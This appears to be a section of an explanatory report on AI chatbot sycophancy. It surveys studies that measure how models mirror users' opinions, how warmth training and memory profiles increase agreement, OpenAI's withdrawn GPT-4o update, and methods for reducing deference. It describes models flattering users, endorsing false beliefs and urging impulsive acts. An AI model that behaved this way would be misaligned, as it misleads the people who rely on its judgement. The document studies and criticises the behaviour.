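Sycophantic agreement can do more damage when people start with a misunderstanding. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), Bo and colleagues studied sycophantic help with a technical task, and Naveed and Fain report that such help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. Novices are badly placed to discount agreement because they have to recognize a mistake to notice that the assistant has endorsed it.

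Some people do realize that a source would have agreed with them anyway. Most of those who followed Carro's sycophantic chatbot throughout, without seeing the right answers, still noticed that it tended to agree with them. The agreement was unsubtle, and a chatbot that kept confirming their guesses about the facts was suspicious. Someone who feels sure of an opinion would expect a good adviser to agree, so agreement gives them no such clue.

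### Warning users, or showing them the other answer

Telling users that the assistant tends to agree may not stop it from influencing them. In the 2026 experiment on warning labels, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but it still influenced them. Anyone who measured only trust might have concluded that the labels worked.

That outcome is less surprising after the calorie experiment, in which people read a disclosure on the same screen as the estimates and still felt surer. A general warning is weaker than that disclosure, because users learn only that the chatbot often agrees too readily and must decide for themselves whether it has done so this time. Most people can believe the warning and still think their own idea is good.

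What the user needs to know is what the chatbot would have said to someone with the opposite opinion. Researchers who test models look at this routinely. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a remark to a question that leans one way, then swap it for a remark that leans the other way, and compare the answers. Their score is the logarithm, to base 10, of this ratio:

how often the model takes a side when the user leans toward it ÷ how often it takes that side when the user leans against it

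A model that says yes to 80% of questions when the user leans toward yes, and 20% when the user leans toward no, has a ratio of 4 and a score of about 0.6. On contested debate questions, Google's small Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.66, a ratio of about 4.6. On personal disputes from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (about 3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about 1.3). This ratio compares answers across users' opinions, while the likelihood ratio in the worked example compares them across true and false claims, so a model that said yes to everything would score zero even though its answers would be useless.

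The six models generally followed users more when the users sounded more certain, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite on the debate questions. So with most of these models, someone who writes "I'm certain" should discount the agreement more than someone who writes "maybe", but it seems unlikely that many people do.

A user can run a rough version of this test by opening a new chat, with no memory of the old one, and claiming to believe the opposite. The worked example assumes that the assistant's own judgment stays the same and that it may or may not mirror the user the second time. If it gives the same answer as before, it can't have been mirroring in the second chat, and the user's confidence should rise to 93%. If it switches sides, the two answers cancel out and the user's confidence should return to 60%. Neither figure depends on how often the assistant mirrors people, which an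 ordinary user has no way of knowing.

Experiments are needed to show whether seeing both answers would make people discount agreement properly, and the calorie study is a reason not to assume it would. Still, two contradictory answers are harder to ignore than a label. Someone who has watched a chatbot call the same plan both wise and foolish can't accept both verdicts, and can see that something is wrong without knowing about sycophancy.

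The readers of the mayoral speech had a comparable advantage. They knew who was in the audience and what it wanted, so they could easily imagine the lawyer saying something else to a different audience. In an ordinary chat, the user is the audience, states the opinion that a speaker trying to please would echo, and sees only one reply. Nothing on the screen looks like a motive, and the contrasting reply that would reveal the mirroring has gone to someone else.

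## Can a chatbot adapt its manner and keep its own judgement?

Some chatbots come close to doing both. In tests from August 2026, the steadiest model expressed almost the same confidence in a claim whether the user seemed to believe it or doubt it. But researchers found that models trained to sound warmer also made more mistakes, and several models sided with users more often when given notes about those users. A friendly manner can therefore affect a model's judgement unless its developers deliberately keep the two separate.

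### What an independent stance requires

A chatbot with an independent stance would give the same verdict to the investor who asked "smart right?" and the one who asked "dumb idea right?" But if one of them added that they were retired and lived off those savings, the verdict should change, because that affects how much they can afford to lose. So a chatbot can take account of who is asking, as long as it relies on facts that bear on the answer.

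Older models often adopted the user's opinion instead of keeping their own judgement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, told seven small models that the user believed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On average, the models gave that answer 63.7% of the time. They took little account of whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, which made a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Newer models weigh sources better. Shapira and colleagues told four of them how often a source had been right before, and the models followed the source more often when its record was better.

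A chatbot's stance should also stay the same when a question is reworded, and even new models do badly at this. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. The models said yes to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than to "Luna is the better choice, right?" Many newer models said yes less often to the "right?" version than to the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" For Claude Fable 5, the difference was 32 points.

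When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models said yes more often than they did to the neutral question, by 24 points on average. The user's preference was just as clear as in the earlier leading question, so the earlier result probably doesn't show a healthy suspicion of such questions. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the question, so a test that uses only one form could make a model look independent when it isn't.

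These results also complicate Bhalla and Gligorić's finding that most models follow users more when the users sound more certain. The strongest effects in that study came from plain statements and commands, whereas Parikh's "right?" is a request for confirmation. The kind of sentence a user writes may matter more than how sure they sound.

### Does a model have a judgement to keep?

One objection is that a language model has no views and only plays characters. It learns to continue text by many writers, and further training makes the helpful assistant its usual character. A different prompt can produce a different character with different opinions. On this view, the agreeable assistant and the blunt one are both performances, so the agreeable one is not abandoning any real judgement.

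Even if this is right, an answer can be informative when no one holds the opinion it expresses. A bathroom scale has no opinions, but its reading is useful because it depends on your weight. It would be less useful if it read two kilos low whenever you wanted a lower number. The likelihood ratio doesn't require an opinion either, since it compares only how often an answer appears when a claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false.

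Atwell and colleagues call a model's stated probabilities "behavioral commitments". If a model gives a claim a 70% probability, then raises it to 95% after hearing the user's opinion but no new evidence, they count the change as sycophantic, whatever is going on inside the model.

If a prompt can change a chatbot's character, it can also change how the chatbot's answers depend on the evidence. Testing the default assistant therefore doesn't show that a companion or tutor built on the same model is equally reliable. Developers would need to test the characters people actually talk to.

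### Declining to take sides

On questions about values, a chatbot can also decline to give a verdict. Someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal might get the main arguments and no conclusion. This can look as evasive as mirroring, but a chatbot that declines gives users with opposite views the same answer, while one that mirrors agrees with each of them. The table shows four possible policies for a chatbot whose own assessment favours option A.

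| | Reply to a user who leans toward A | Reply to a user who leans toward B |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirrors the user** | A | B |
| **Keeps an independent stance** | A | A |
| **Declines to take sides** | No verdict | No verdict |
| **Declines only when it would disagree** | A | No verdict |

A chatbot that always declines to say which option is better doesn't give you false support, and it can still provide facts and arguments that help you decide.

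The last policy, in which a chatbot is "balanced" only with people it would otherwise contradict, is a form of partial mirroring that is harder to spot. A user who knows about the policy can read silence as disagreement and loses no information, but anyone else will take the silence for neutrality and miss the warning.

Some models in Parikh's experiment seem to have declined to pick a favourite. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model that always had a favourite would say yes half the time. The models said yes 48% of the time when the neutral question named only one option, but 31% when it named both, because they more often said no to each. Parikh interprets this as declining to rank two matters of taste, although a forced yes or no is a crude way to express that.

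Declining makes less sense when a question has a factual answer. In an example from *Pander Score*, a boss is convinced that a deal will close, and an employee who has met the clients is nearly certain it won't. If the employee says there is still hope, they move toward the boss's view without endorsing it. This is partial convergence on stance, and a test that records only agreement or disagreement would miss it.

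### What developers say they want

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists default behaviours from the 2024 version, including assuming an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. The longer February 2025 version went further, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that models should now search for the truth with users and take clear stances on issues such as disinformation.

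According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. The document therefore asks the assistant to be polite in manner while using its own judgement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives users and developers a lot of control by ranking whose instructions take priority. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), which keeps this ranking, the model should follow instructions unless they fall into certain categories that require refusal or a safer answer. This works well for a request like "keep it short and casual". "Stop contradicting me" is harder, because the user may want a gentler tone, a different verdict or both.

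Developers also want chatbots to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, quote OpenAI's aim of making models "empathetic" and "engaging", and cite Anthropic's 2024 post *Claude's Character* for the aim of a "warm relationship" with users. They point out that developers who train a personality as a separate goal assume that changing a model's style leaves the rest of it unchanged.

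### The update that OpenAI withdrew

That assumption failed publicly about ten weeks after OpenAI published the February document. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. So the update affected what the model told people to do, as well as how it sounded.

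OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the model because users who tried it had responded well. The experiments on trust have the same limitation, since most asked people to rate a chatbot right after using it.

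In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and standing instructions, test more widely before release and give users more control. It argued that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a personality is sensible if the choice affects only the model's manner. But we can't tell from this episode whether it does, because OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of a friendlier style from the effect of training on users' approval.

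### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, making them warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The table shows how this increase varied with what the user added to the question.

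| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **The question alone** | 7.4 |
| **The question and admiration for the model** | 5.2 |
| **The question and sadness** | 11.9 |
| **The question and a false belief** | 11.0 |
| **The question, a false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

The false belief widened that 11-point gap, but about two thirds of it was there when the user had expressed no opinion. Agreeing with users therefore explains only part of the accuracy the models lost through warmth training.

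The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Most of the models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. So changing a model's manner doesn't always harm its judgement, and the damage came from something about warmth.

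The warm style may have caused errors partly by encouraging agreement. It included empathy, words like "we", informal language and "validating language", and it is hard to validate people thousands of times without sometimes suggesting that they are right. The rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to preserve the facts, and the researchers compared a sample of 50 replies with the originals, but the experiment can't show which part of the style caused the errors. Informal language might be harmless on its own.

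These models were warm to every user and did not copy anyone, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot matches a particular person's punctuation or pace. The models are also older, and large developers may use training methods that avoid the problem. Asking for warmth in a prompt, with no extra training, had smaller and less consistent effects, but accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated a false belief.

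### What a chatbot remembers about you

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users to personalize replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested how such notes affect a model's advice. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. In the original versions of these conflicts, Reddit users had blamed the person asking.

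The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

| | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the full history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
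| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile had more effect than the full history, although it contained less information. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, asking a model to tailor its reply to someone can also change its verdict.

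Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated conversations containing no personal details, sycophantic replies still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long conversation may weaken a model's judgement even when the model isn't mirroring anyone.

GPT-5.1 is an encouraging exception, since neither the history nor the profile changed its verdicts significantly. But its verdicts were not especially critical, as it cleared the user in 41% of cases with no history.

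The researchers also looked at political opinions that users hadn't stated. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, with and without a student's history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own politics on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference, but explanations matched the students' views more closely when the model could guess those views well. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher with a very accurate guess than with no guess.

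Leaving your opinion out of a question therefore may not hide it from a chatbot that remembers your other conversations. Memory also has legitimate uses. A chatbot with an independent stance would consider your income when you ask whether you can afford a car, but it would ignore your politics when you ask whether a tax would raise money, because they don't affect the answer.

### How far models follow their users

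Models can follow users for different reasons, which Atwell and colleagues' method helps separate by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of the same opinion from someone else. In GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the shift toward a user's opinion also appeared when another person held it, so the model was mostly treating opinions as evidence, perhaps too readily. The small Llama 3.2 3B shifted only when the opinion was the user's, so it was deferring to the user in particular.

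Atwell and colleagues also tried to remove the deference by training an even smaller Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier estimates. The extra pull of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). But it fell partly because the model became easier for others to sway, with the pull of a third party's opinion rising from about zero to 0.66.

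The models in that study are small or fairly old. *Pander Score* covers 18 models, including the leading ones of August 2026, though not those released later that year. Two language models wrote the prompts, which concerned 349 factual claims. The users in these prompts ranged from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. The same two models then judged how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed in the claim.

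The score is 100 times the slope of the model's confidence against the user's, with both measured in log-odds. At 0, the model's confidence doesn't depend on the user's, and at 100 it shifts as much as the user's does. The researchers scored ordinary conversation separately from instructions, in which the user sets a task that assumes the claim is true.

| | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
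| **Claude Fable 5** | 1 | 19 |
| **Muse Spark 1.1** | 5 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7 | 18 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 14 | 34 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 16 | 65 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 28 | 70 |

Suppose a model would express 50% confidence in a claim to a user who seemed undecided. With a score of 28, it would express about 35% to a user who seemed 10% sure and 65% to one who seemed 90% sure. With a score of 70, the figures would be 18% and 82%. With a score of 1, it would stay within one percentage point of 50% for both users.

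All 18 models followed users more under instructions. Some of that would be harmless, since someone who asks for debate talking points doesn't need to hear that the other side may be right. The researchers therefore kept only prompts where an accurate answer clearly mattered. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. It could be dangerous for the model to write the report without questioning that premise.

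The order of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. One judge gave every model a higher instruction score than the other judge did, by 6 to 34 points. The wording of the prompts also affected the scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one of the two language models than on prompts written by the other, so Claude Fable 5's score of 1 probably averages a positive result and a negative one. The test uses single messages, and a model that resists a user's first message might give way after ten.

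A model that never changed its answers would also score 0, so the score needs to go with a test, like the one by Shapira and colleagues, of whether the model changes its answers when given good evidence.

### Removing deference without making a model stubborn

If a model processed a user's opinion separately from the evidence, developers could block the opinion's influence without affecting how the model uses the evidence. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports some separation in three small models. The models registered the user's opinion at one stage of processing and settled on an answer at a later one. A limited set of attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed much of the sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact on questions where the user gave no opinion.

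That accuracy check can't show whether the models would still accept a correction from a user who was right. Shapira and colleagues came closer to testing this by removing a tiny set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy in other small models. The models kept most of their general abilities but became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Deference and useful updating seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms, so removing one without damaging the other may be difficult.

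Chen and colleagues also found that a different set of attention heads was involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?", so a fix for one kind of pressure might do nothing for another.

Changing how the model reasons may work better. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some models worse. They then gave models ten worked examples of a longer procedure, in which the model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, works out an answer from general knowledge and only then replies. This is much like opening a second chat and claiming the opposite opinion, except that the model does it for the user.

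On debate questions, the procedure brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to real evidence, an ability the cruder methods put at risk. But the procedure can overcorrect. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned against users on these questions, and the procedure made it lean further.

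### Can a chatbot disagree without losing the user?

Developers have less reason to build a chatbot with an independent stance if people dislike using it. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective chatbot lower for respect and trust, but it was also blunt, which may have lowered the ratings. A more useful test would compare two chatbots that give the same unwelcome verdict, one bluntly and one tactfully.

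The closest evidence comes from the imagined disputes in the 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues. Siding with the user seems to have raised moral trust much less when the replies sounded friendly, meaning that a friendly chatbot lost almost no moral trust by telling people they were wrong.

This is promising but statistically weak, and it doesn't show whether friendliness made criticism more acceptable or made agreement less convincing.

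If warmth makes disagreement easier to accept, developers face a trade-off, because training models for warmth made them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but say it is still unclear whether this would preserve both qualities. Replies in the receptive style that Isley and colleagues describe, which acknowledges the user's view before discussing its flaws, could also serve as examples.

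Sometimes a chatbot can correct a user without dwelling on the disagreement. In one test in *Pander Score*, a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated figure about health. Grok 4.6 wrote the sign with that figure, while Claude Fable 5 replaced it with the range that reviews of the research support. The researchers didn't ask users how they would feel about this, and some might object to a changed number more than to a polite note explaining it.
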